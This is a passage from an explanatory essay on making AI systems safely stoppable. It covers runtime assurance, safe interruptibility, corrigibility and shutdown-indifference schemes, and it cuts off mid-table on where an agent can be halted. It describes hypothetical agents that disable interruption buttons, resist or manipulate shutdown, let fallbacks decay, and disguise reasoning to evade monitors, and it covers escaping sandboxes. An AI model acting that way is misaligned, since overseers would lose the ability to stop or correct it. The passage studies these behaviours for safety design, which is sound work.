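Some designs intervene more gently. A filter changes the advanced controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine in R, rather than replacing the command entirely. The car might then slow slightly where a Simplex switch would brake hard. Hobbs and colleagues note that this avoids abrupt back-and-forth switching but generally requires more computation.

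### Checking the escape plan while the machine runs

Calculating R is easy for a car that brakes in a straight line, but very hard for a machine whose state takes dozens of numbers to describe. Engineers often settle for a smaller region that they can prove lies inside R. The induction still works with the smaller region, but the monitor will reject some commands that the fallback could have recovered from.

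*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a design in which the advanced controller may leave the proven region if it first submits a series of commands that leads back. The system simulates the commands and stores them if they pass. If a later proposal fails, the machine follows the stored commands back to the proven region, and the fallback keeps control from then on. Engineers have less to prove in advance, but the advanced controller must produce commands that pass the simulation while the machine is moving.

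*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need a verified fallback. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the fallback builds a complete escape plan that starts with that command. A checker simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe indefinitely. If the checker accepts the plan, the machine stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command. If the checker rejects the plan or runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.

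The induction now applies to plans. The machine starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it, so it always has a safe plan stored. Even if someone switched off both the advanced controller and the fallback, the machine would still have a safe way to finish. This requires that the part that stores and executes the plan keeps running, and that the checker was correct when it accepted the plan.

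#### The F-16 collision study

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that started on a large circle and flew straight towards the opposite side, on course to meet in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compressed a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was meant mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and nobody had proved that the networks prevented collisions even for two. In the first stored plan, every aircraft would circle clockwise forever. The checker required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

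| Aircraft | Closest distance with the original system | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The four-aircraft case is the most informative about how much a safety system disrupts normal operation. The original system kept the aircraft safe but sent them far off course, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass much closer together and disturbed their routes less. Checking a specific plan can therefore give the advanced controller more freedom than a cautious general rule does.

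With fifteen aircraft, the closest pair came within half a foot of the limit. A controller that pursues its goal as directly as the monitor allows will often end up near the limit, where small errors in the model matter most. The limit was generous, since the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet, but a real system would need that margin.

Computing speed could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. If one processor simulates fifteen aircraft in turn, it can look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, but a 90-degree turn at the fastest advised rate takes thirty seconds. When the checker cannot finish, the aircraft follow their stored plans, which keeps them safe but may prevent them from making progress.

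A second theorem in the same work gives three conditions for the advanced controller to keep full control: its commands must always leave a way out, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every safe plan. A real system is unlikely to meet all three all the time. Safety alone is easy to guarantee, because a checker could reject everything. The F-16s would then fly in circles until they ran out of fuel, a limit left out of the simulated plans.

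### Attempts in 2026 to reduce the cost

Two designs from 2026 try to reduce the cost of keeping a machine stoppable. One gives the safety system better information so that it intervenes less often, and the other enlarges the set of states from which the machine can recover.

#### Lane data for a cautious safety system

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design in which a simple laser-based detector stops a car when the AI driver misses an obstacle. That detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so it also brakes for obstacles that are safely in the next lane. The new design gives the detector the AI's lane data. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther away.

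In simulation, the car drove past an obstacle in a neighbouring lane ten times with each system. The AI driver alone finished every run in about 10.5 seconds. With the earlier design the car finished one run, and with the lane data it finished seven, taking about 15 seconds each time. None of the three systems hit anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the AI driver alone hit it every time, while both protected versions stopped every time, which ended the run.

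A car that stops behind an obstacle is safe but stuck. In a separate simulator, the safety system therefore reported the missed obstacle to the route planner, so the planner could look for another route before the car had to brake. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety system can, under certain conditions, safely use data from the AI it guards against, although safety standards generally prohibit this. The safety system must not take data from any step that also feeds the AI's obstacle detection. For example, if one program cleans up the laser scan for both and accidentally deletes a pedestrian, neither will detect her. The lane detector meets this condition because it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor uses its output.

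The new link does add some risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that faulty lane data leads directly to a failure of the car, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that faulty lane data misleads the safety system. When both detectors have failed, the chance that the car fails is

- f₁ with the earlier design
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the lane data
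- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety system.

If all three probabilities are 50%, the results are 50%, 62.5% and 75%. Neither design offers a guarantee in this situation. Bansal and colleagues consider the extra risk acceptable in exchange for fewer needless stops.

Whether they are right depends on how often the two detectors fail together. Their condition concerns the flow of data between programs, but both programs use the same sensors, so low sun could blind both at once. The study assumes that the sensors work, that lane detection is correct and that obstacles stand still. With ten runs per case, the improvement is promising for parked cars but is little evidence of how the system would handle pedestrians.

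#### Several fallbacks for a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked with a parcel-delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path. Whether the fallback can steer the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends, and only a small region of states allows recovery on every possible bend.

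They therefore divide bends into ranges and calculate a safe region for each range in advance. While driving, the robot looks at the path ahead and needs to be recoverable only for the bends that are actually coming. It also has several fallbacks, which differ in settings such as speed, and it may carry out a command if any one of them could recover afterwards. In symbols, if A(j, k) is the safe region of fallback j for range k, the recoverable set becomes

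R = ⋃ⱼ ⋂ₖ A(j, k),

where k runs only over the ranges that the robot may meet while fallback j is recovering. Leaving out irrelevant bends makes each intersection larger, and adding fallbacks enlarges the union. In the braking example, a car whose fallbacks included steering onto an empty hard shoulder could likewise drive faster than 34.6 m/s.

The check is quick because most of the calculation happens in advance. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between two decisions. Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulation and on a real robot. They report that it kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when the robot ran on a controller trained to imitate driving.

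The larger set depends on an accurate forecast of the path. If roadworks force the robot into a sharper bend before it has recovered, it may be in a state that none of its fallbacks can handle. Someone also has to build, verify and maintain each additional fallback.

### When nobody can calculate the recoverable set

The hospital's AI filter from the first section has no equivalent of the braking formula. Whether the older filter could safely take over depends on whether an intruder is already inside the network, what new methods attackers have developed, and how the wards would cope with the change. The staff cannot measure all of this, let alone list every state the filter's next action might lead to.

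The staff can still check some conditions before relying on the AI filter. The older filter should be running, its rules should be recent, and it should have enough capacity for current traffic. If any of these conditions fails, the hospital probably can't stop the AI filter safely, and the staff should fix the problem before relying on the AI filter further.

Such a checklist is useful, but the proof needs a region in which *every* state is recoverable. The checklist only rules out unrecoverable states, and some of the states that pass may be unrecoverable for reasons nobody thought of. For example, an intruder who had been in the network for a week would not change the result of any of the three checks. The induction then fails at its first step, because the staff do not know that the system starts in R.

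In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with robots and vehicles that use large AI models. They propose using these models to help turn sensor data into an explicit description of the surrounding objects, positions and rules, but not to control the machine directly. Other software can check decisions against this description, and a Simplex system guards the machine while it runs. They acknowledge that the description will often be incomplete in open environments and that better perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty.

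They therefore want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions no longer hold, instead of guessing. A monitor can then switch to the fallback, which is better than relying on a wrong answer. But the fallback has to handle a situation that the system has just failed to interpret, and too many such cases at once can overwhelm it, as they did Waymo's remote staff.

The most useful idea to take from Simplex is probably that a system must have a workable fallback before it acts. A hospital would therefore test the handover to the older filter before giving the AI filter any new powers. If R cannot be calculated, this is good practice but no longer a guarantee.

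### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to recover the guarantee by building better models of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty about those effects. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides checkable evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

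The braking example has all of these parts. The laws of motion are the world model, "do not hit the obstacle" is the specification, and the induction serves as the verifier. Guaranteed safe AI would extend the method to systems with much broader abilities. Where a proof is impossible, it would use an upper bound on the probability of harm instead.

Such a bound has to be very tight for a system that acts often. If each decision has a probability of at most p of taking the system out of R, the probability that it leaves R within n decisions is at most np. At ten decisions a second, a system makes 36,000 an hour, so a bound of one in a million per decision guarantees only that the risk is at most 3.6% an hour. Civil aviation, by comparison, treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour.

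The main argument for the approach is that testing cannot support such figures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this overstates what the test shows, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

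They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But the physics that bridge engineers rely on is the same for every bridge and does not change in response to their designs. Attackers study a hospital's defences and adapt to them, and nobody has a comparable theory of what they will do next.

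The definition nevertheless requires a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. An overly cautious model, like an overly cautious monitor, allows the AI to do very little. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, such as a controller for a chemical plant. For a general-purpose AI that deals with strangers, the world model may be harder to build than the AI itself.

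Even a successful guarantee would not automatically make a system safe to stop. For the guarantee to cover stopping the hospital's AI filter, the world model would have to include the older filter and the confusion during the handover, and the specification would have to limit the harm that follows an interruption, whenever it happens.

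## Does an AI that accepts shutdown also shut down safely?

Runtime assurance does not depend on how the main controller behaves, because a separate switch controls when the fallback takes over. AI theorists worry about systems capable enough to interfere with that switch or manipulate the person who operates it. They have looked for goals and training methods that would leave a system with no incentive to do either. Most of this work is meant to make systems accept being stopped, but some of it also affects how safe the stop is, occasionally for the worse.

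### What an agent learns from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that led to the highest totals. Interruptions can distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. Because of these interruptions, going outside earns less on average than the designers intended, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

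Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) with another, such as "stand still". An agent has *safe interruptibility* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. The chance that an interruption takes effect can rise towards certainty over time, as long as it rises slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

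Whether a learning method has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, b) for any action b)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

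The factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a DeepMind paper (Leike and colleagues, 2017), includes a small test of interruptibility. An agent crosses a grid of tiles to reach a target. One tile on the shortest route has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends. A detour leads to a button that disables the interruptions. The agent should take the direct route and accept the chance of being stopped.

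Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the detour loses 2, and γ is 1. Sarsa uses the action actually taken on the tile, which half the time is a forced halt that earns nothing and half the time is a step towards the target. The agent therefore values the direct route at 5 points and the detour at 8, and learns to press the button. Q-learning uses the best action available on the tile even when an interruption prevents it, so the agent values the direct route at 10 and does not press the button.

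Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update its estimate using the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that these results require a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. They therefore do not cover a capable agent that knows it has an off switch.

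*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at once. If people often stop one car, the car behind it may learn from the delays even though nobody has interrupted that second car. Agents that learn independently can avoid this if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

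These results don't address the state in which an interruption leaves the world. "Stand still" counts as an interruption whether the robot is in an empty corridor or on a railway crossing. Safe interruptibility can even remove an incentive to stop safely. In cliff walking, an exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that sometimes moves at random has to walk past a cliff. Q-learning finds the shortest route, along the edge, because it values each step as if the agent will make no random moves afterwards. Sarsa accounts for the random moves and learns to keep its distance from the edge.

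The same applies to interruptions. If the hospital's AI filter loses reward whenever an interruption harms patients, Sarsa could teach it to avoid states in which a sudden stop does damage, such as being halfway through a change to the network's settings. Q-learning would ignore those losses because it values every state as if the filter could carry on. This keeps an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but also from learning to prepare for them.

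### Corrigibility and the problem of balance

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, asks for more than an agent that learns nothing bad from interruptions. As Carey and Everitt quote it, a corrigible agent must

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
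- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The third condition comes closest to covering what happens after a stop. If the hospital counts its older filter as a safety measure, a corrigible AI filter would at least report that the older one had broken. But none of the listed conditions requires that the stop itself do little harm.

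Writing a goal that produces such behaviour has proved difficult. The obvious approach is to give the agent one reward for its normal task and another for shutting down when asked, but the two must balance exactly. If the agent expects 100 points from the task, a shutdown reward of 20 gives it an incentive to block the request, while a reward of 150 gives it an incentive to provoke one, for example by alarming the staff. Any fixed shutdown reward soon becomes wrong because the expected value of the task keeps changing.

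*Utility indifference* adjusts the balance automatically. Let A be the reward that the agent expects from its task if no shutdown request comes, and B the reward it expects from shutting down if one does. The designers add a compensation of A − B to the shutdown reward. If a request comes with probability p, the agent's expected total is

(1 − p)A + p(B + A − B) = A.

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent has no incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown, and that it may create other agents that don't obey. The hospital's older filter is equipment of this kind, so if maintaining it took any computing capacity, an indifferent AI filter would do better to let it decay.

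The formula also rewards what Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, calls managing the news, which means arranging for the button to be pressed only when things go badly. Suppose a task is equally likely to earn 100 points or nothing, so A is 50. If the agent arranges for a shutdown request in exactly the cases that would earn nothing, every case without a request is a success, and A rises to 100. The compensation then raises the failures to 100 as well. An indifferent filter would therefore benefit from being switched off just as an attack was about to succeed, when the hospital most needs it.

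*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids both problems. The agent plans for both a world in which the shutdown request comes and one in which it doesn't, and ignores any influence it has over which one occurs. It therefore has a reason to prepare for shutdown. The shutdown reward determines what it prepares for, and in Carey and Everitt's version that reward only penalises a failure to shut down. If the designers also subtracted the harm that patients suffer afterwards, the same agent would have a reason to keep the older filter working. This would change the mathematics only modestly, but the designers would need a usable measure of the harm.

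### Caution, the formal counterpart of a safe stop

Carey and Everitt include the aftermath directly. In their model, H = 0 means that a person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the person, and U with the subscript S=0 is the value if the system shuts down regardless of what else happens. They define obedience and caution formally, along with a third property, vigilance:

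- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system always shuts down on request, even if the request is one that the person would not normally make.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- *Caution*: E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down has a non-negative expected value for the person.

An agent that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious has what they call *shutdown instructability*. They prove that such an agent benefits the person on average, and the proof is short. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks and the obedient agent stops. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Taken together, this gives

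E[U] ≥ E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0.

Obedience and vigilance give the first inequality, and caution gives the second.

An agent is *non-obstructive* if having it remains at least as good as shutting it down, even if the person's values change and they behave differently as a result. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, as long as the change does not itself make the person less vigilant. The theorem does not require the agent to be cautious, so a non-obstructive agent can leave people in full control of the switch and still make every use of it harmful.

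In the hospital example, let U be the expected daily delay before the hospital bought the AI filter (40 patient-hours) minus the present delay. The filter then develops a fault that raises the delay to 55 patient-hours.

| Situation | Expected delay per day | U |
|---|---|---|
| AI filter working properly | 6 hours | +34 |
| AI filter running with the fault | 55 hours | −15 |
| AI filter off, traffic unfiltered | 60 hours | −20 |
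| AI filter off, older filter running | 30 hours | +10 |

If the hospital has no fallback, vigilant staff will leave the faulty filter on, because −15 is better than −20. The patients are then worse off than before the hospital bought the filter, however obedient it is. If the older filter is ready, stopping is worth +10, and the staff switch the AI filter off. Whether the same AI counts as cautious depends on whether the hospital has a fallback, so training alone cannot guarantee caution.

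Caution is also a weaker requirement than it looks, because it only has to hold on average. Suppose that stopping the filter is worth +10 on 95 days in 100, but −150 on the other five, when an attack is under way. The average is +2, so the filter counts as cautious, even though stopping it would be disastrous on the days when staff are most likely to suspect a fault. The recoverable set in a Simplex system is stricter, because the fallback must cope from every state the machine may enter. Carey and Everitt mention that a separate shutdown problem can be set up at each moment. This would help, but each problem would still average over what might be happening at the time.

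Earlier benefits can also offset the harm of a stop, because U covers the whole outcome, including what the system did before it stopped. If the filter spares patients 34 hours of delay a day for 30 days, it saves 1,020 hours. If stopping then causes 500 hours of delay, the total is still +520 and the filter passes, even though the limit for a safe stop doesn't allow earlier benefits to offset the harm.

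The methods for producing these properties mostly assume caution. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference gives a weak form of shutdown instructability, but one of the conditions is that shutting down never has a negative expected value, whatever the agent does. For causal indifference, they assume that the best policies are cautious. Their own method lets the agent maximise its reward only among policies that have all three properties. This ensures caution if any such policy exists, but it requires the agent to know what people value. They acknowledge that designers who could write those values down could simply tell the agent to maximise them.

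They suggest approximating caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. This makes sense for a robot that might knock something over. It seems less promising for the hospital's filter, because people come to rely on it more when it does its job well.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes removing the incentive to delay shutdown by training agents to have incomplete preferences. By his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, which requires no claim about feelings. An agent that sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y lacks a preference between them.

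A lack of preference can disappear when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will take whichever one gains a fourth dollar. But someone who can't decide between a career as an accountant and one as a clown will probably remain undecided if one of them pays a dollar more. Thornley calls this second kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*. If an agent were merely indifferent between stopping early and working longer to earn $1, it would prefer working longer to earn $2, and so would have a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley therefore wants the agent to have a preferential gap between any two histories in which shutdown comes at different times. The agent can still prefer to earn more when comparing histories of the same length.

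Agents also have to choose under uncertainty, so Thornley adds a rule called *timestep dominance*. The agent must prefer one option to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility for every possible shutdown time, and more for at least one.

Suppose an agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or spend some effort blocking it. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 1 point at step 1 and has a 90% chance of being shut down at step 2. If it blocks the button, it earns nothing at step 1, but the chance of shutdown falls to 10%. Either way, it earns 2 more points if it survives until step 3.

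| Action | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Overall expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its overall total blocks the button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because Leave is better in both middle columns. He argues that resisting shutdown always uses some time, energy or computing power, so some way of not resisting will always dominate it.

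To train such agents, he would run the same situation several times and erase the agent's memory after each run. He would multiply the reward for each run by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length. The reward therefore shrinks each time the agent repeats a length, and an agent that cannot remember its earlier choices does best by choosing at random.

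An agent designed to accept shutdown can also act recklessly, because it won't give up points to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by honest work, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or 2 points by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it survives, both options earn the same afterwards. Stealing dominates, so the agent steals. Thornley argues that this is unavoidable. If we relabel "work" as "disable the button" and "steal" as "carry on with the task", the numbers stay the same, so an agent that would give up a point to avoid shutdown by working honestly would also give up a point to disable the button. He proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it so that stealing itself earns less.

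The same arithmetic applies to preparing for a shutdown. Thornley's model counts utility only until the button is pressed, so it leaves out any harm that occurs afterwards. Suppose the hospital's AI filter can earn 5 points by working at full capacity, or 4 if it spends some of that capacity on updating the older filter, which will help only after a shutdown. Neglecting the update earns one point more no matter when the shutdown comes, so it dominates, and an agent that follows the dominance rule perfectly will let its fallback go out of date.

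Thornley's remedy for stealing should work here too. If the designers give the agent 2 points for every step in which the older filter is up to date, updating it earns 6 points, compared with 5 for not updating it, so the agent keeps it ready. The designers have to reward readiness while the system is running, because a penalty for harm after the shutdown would come too late to count.

Thornley also distinguishes an authorised shutdown from other ways of being put out of action. His agents can take care to avoid being hit by a car, because only pressing the button ends a history. The hospital's watchdog program could not make this distinction when it restarted a filter that staff had deliberately switched off. The distinction also leaves the filter with an incentive to prepare for crashes. If its score depends on how well the wards are doing, including while it has crashed, it has a reason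 to keep a fallback ready, and staff could use the same fallback after an authorised stop.

But the design prevents only deliberate resistance. Thornley gives the example of a money-making agent that builds a lemonade stand in the best spot for customers, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Similarly, a filter can become indispensable by blocking attacks well, without using any resources to resist shutdown, so timestep dominance gives it no reason to avoid becoming indispensable.

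### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method starts from almost any existing goal and changes it so that the agent accepts corrections, including shutdown, that come through a designated channel. It has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse corrections. Since refusing costs nothing, spending effort on disabling the channel becomes pointless.
2. For each action, predict the total reward that the agent would earn under the original goal if it refused all corrections.
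3. Pay the agent that predicted amount when it chooses the action, whether or not it actually refuses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The agent's choices depend only on this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal for later. The values in the gridworld with the interruption tile change as follows, with the same invented numbers as before.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
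|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent's best choice is to refuse shutdown. Banning refusal would lead it to press the button first. Under the transformed goal, its best choice is to go directly and accept shutdown, however small δ is. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds where standard training did not. In an experiment with language models, writing a version of the method into the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

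Hudson claims that the transformation does not reduce performance, and proves this for the period up to the first correction request. That comparison does not cover what happens after a shutdown. Hudson discusses Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutdown should do no harm, but leaves that requirement to the original goal.

This may be difficult because the agent's reward is based on a prediction in which it refuses to shut down. If the original goal penalises harm to patients after an authorised shutdown, the penalty hardly affects the prediction, because in the predicted future that shutdown never happens. As with Thornley's agents, the designers would probably have to reward a working fallback at every step. The method works by making it pointless to spend effort on preventing corrections, so it gives no protection against dependence that develops without such effort. Hudson advises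 designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always lowers the agent's reward at least slightly, but dependence can develop because the agent is useful, and designers cannot easily penalise that.

### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes up an idea that Martin, Everitt and Hutter explored in 2016 and Goldstein and Robinson developed later. Designers would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down and make that goal hard to achieve. An ordinary system would fail and do useful work, its secondary goal, while a dangerously capable one would succeed and switch itself off.

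Conitzer would place the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed software environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can break out and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. For example, designers who fear the AI might gain free access to the internet could set up a public web page that shuts it down at the first visit. An AI that gained such access would then visit that page before doing anything else.

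He gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, but it needs strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system at that weaker level before building a stronger one, the system must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop. But a company that had just lost its best model might well strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

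Conitzer pays more attention to how the AI shuts down than Thornley or Hudson do. He wants it to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without influencing the world much, and would make this part of its goal. He is mainly concerned about what the AI might do while shutting down, such as launching other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. But when people rely on a system, stopping it has a large influence on the world even if the AI does nothing else. If a chemical plant's controller quickly pressed its own shutdown button and did nothing else, the vessel would be left to overheat.

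Conitzer considers a powerful AI that fails to shut itself down for years, while people become extremely dependent on it. Then one day it finds a way out of its inner sandbox and shuts down. People could perhaps return to an earlier model, if the damage were not too immediate. But if a widely publicised discovery had shown the AI how to escape, earlier models might use it too. The main system and the fallback would then fail together, like the X-29's three digital computers, which had the same programming error. He suggests making the inner sandbox a puzzle that an AI solves either at once or never, so that any shutdown comes before people depend on the system.

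This would help against a late surprise, but a protective system with such a goal would also accept an attacker's help in escaping its sandbox. The design looks better suited to experiments with new, poorly understood models than to a service that patients depend on.

### The safety tax

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some of these designs give up too much performance. He criticizes work that trains agents to be neutral about the length of their histories. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in gridworlds where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, and the agents scored almost perfectly.

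Thorstad objects that this measure does not reflect how much an agent loses by being neutral. Suppose that a short game allows one coin and a longer one allows two. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects two. A neutral agent chooses between the lengths at random and collects 1.5 on average, but both get the maximum score for usefulness. If the longer game offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 50.5. With two lengths, a perfectly neutral agent still gets at least half of the best total, but with ten lengths, only one of which allows much to be collected, it may get little more than a tenth.

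He likens an agent that compares only histories of the same length to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, and the agent likewise ignores how its actions affect how long it can go on doing useful work.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Another defence is that much of the loss follows from what the designers want. The neutral agent misses the coins that it could have collected only by delaying its own shutdown, and an agent that gives up nothing to stay switched on has to miss some of them. In this example, the agent loses no coins by being neutral about the time of shutdown if people alone can change it.

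Thornley also has a partial answer, which is that timestep dominance doesn't make an agent short-sighted in general. Suppose it can either take 1 point now and get nothing later, or take nothing now and get 10 points at every later step. Taking the point is better if shutdown comes at step 2, and investing is better if it comes later, so neither option dominates. An agent that also follows a rule to maximise its expected total will then invest. Hudson still considers a performance penalty possible with Thornley's approach, and adds that such agents treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson's own method is meant to avoid the penalty, so the objection does not apply to every design.

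Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary, because the arguments that AI systems would resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe rest on assumptions that nobody has adequately defended. He points out that his dog prefers to eat whatever it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous. The off-switch game, a model of when an AI should defer to a person, relies on the same idea.

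However, an AI that obeys only because a request is good evidence may stop obeying when it has better evidence. The hospital's filter might detect an attack that the staff don't know about and conclude that their request is a mistake. It could be right about the attack, or it could be mistaken because of the fault that led them to ask. It seems worth accepting some disadvantages to have a stop that doesn't depend on the judgement of a system whose judgement is in doubt.

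### Should a system ever refuse a dangerous stop?

Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may vary with them. Engineers would agree, since an aircraft like the X-29 should not switch off all its flight computers in mid-air, whoever gives the command.

But Carey and Everitt's result on non-obstruction implies that if an agent might disobey even a very unlikely request, there is some change in the person's values under which they would be worse off with the agent than without it. Letting an AI refuse dangerous stops also creates a bad incentive, because the more people depend on a system, the more often stopping it is dangerous. An AI filter with this permission could gain the right to ignore the staff by letting the older filter decay.

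A better solution is to let the people in charge decide whether a system stops, and let circumstances determine only how it stops. A category 1 stop already works this way on factory machines, where the saw brakes before its power is cut but can't prevent the stop. Carey and Everitt suggest something similar when they warn that directly switching off a system running an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, shutdown should end the agent's influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". The S in their formulas could stand for a completed handover instead of a loss of power.

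This definition creates a risk because a handover takes time, and a system that manages its own handover can prolong it. The operators could set a deadline after which the power goes off regardless, but the deadline is safe only if the fallback can take over by then. Or they could have a separate controller carry out the handover, as in a Simplex system, so that the AI only has to give up control. The theories of compliance could then be applied to whether the AI gives up control, while the safety of the shutdown would depend on a fallback that someone has built, tested and kept running.

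## Can an AI agent's task be stopped halfway without harm?

Unlike the hospital's filter, which does the same work all day, an AI agent works through a task and may be stopped halfway. A language model chooses the agent's next action, and an ordinary program carries it out through tools such as email, databases and payment services.

Suppose a company has an agent move its payroll to a new system before Friday's payday. The agent follows six steps:

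1. Copy the records of 400 employees into the new system.
2. Email the employees that their payslips will now come from the new system.
3. Cancel Friday's payments in the old system.
4. Register the employees' accounts with the bank so that the new system can pay them.
5. Send Friday's payments from the new system.
6. Delete the records in the old system.

After step 3, the payroll manager notices a wrong salary in the new system and stops the agent, which has registered 150 of the 400 accounts. The old system will no longer pay anyone on Friday, and the new one can't pay anyone yet. Everyone would have been paid if the agent had never started, and nearly everyone would have been paid correctly if it had finished.

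### Six places to halt an agent

The manager also has to decide what to switch off. Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent, and different organisations usually control them.

| Site of the halt | What stops | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
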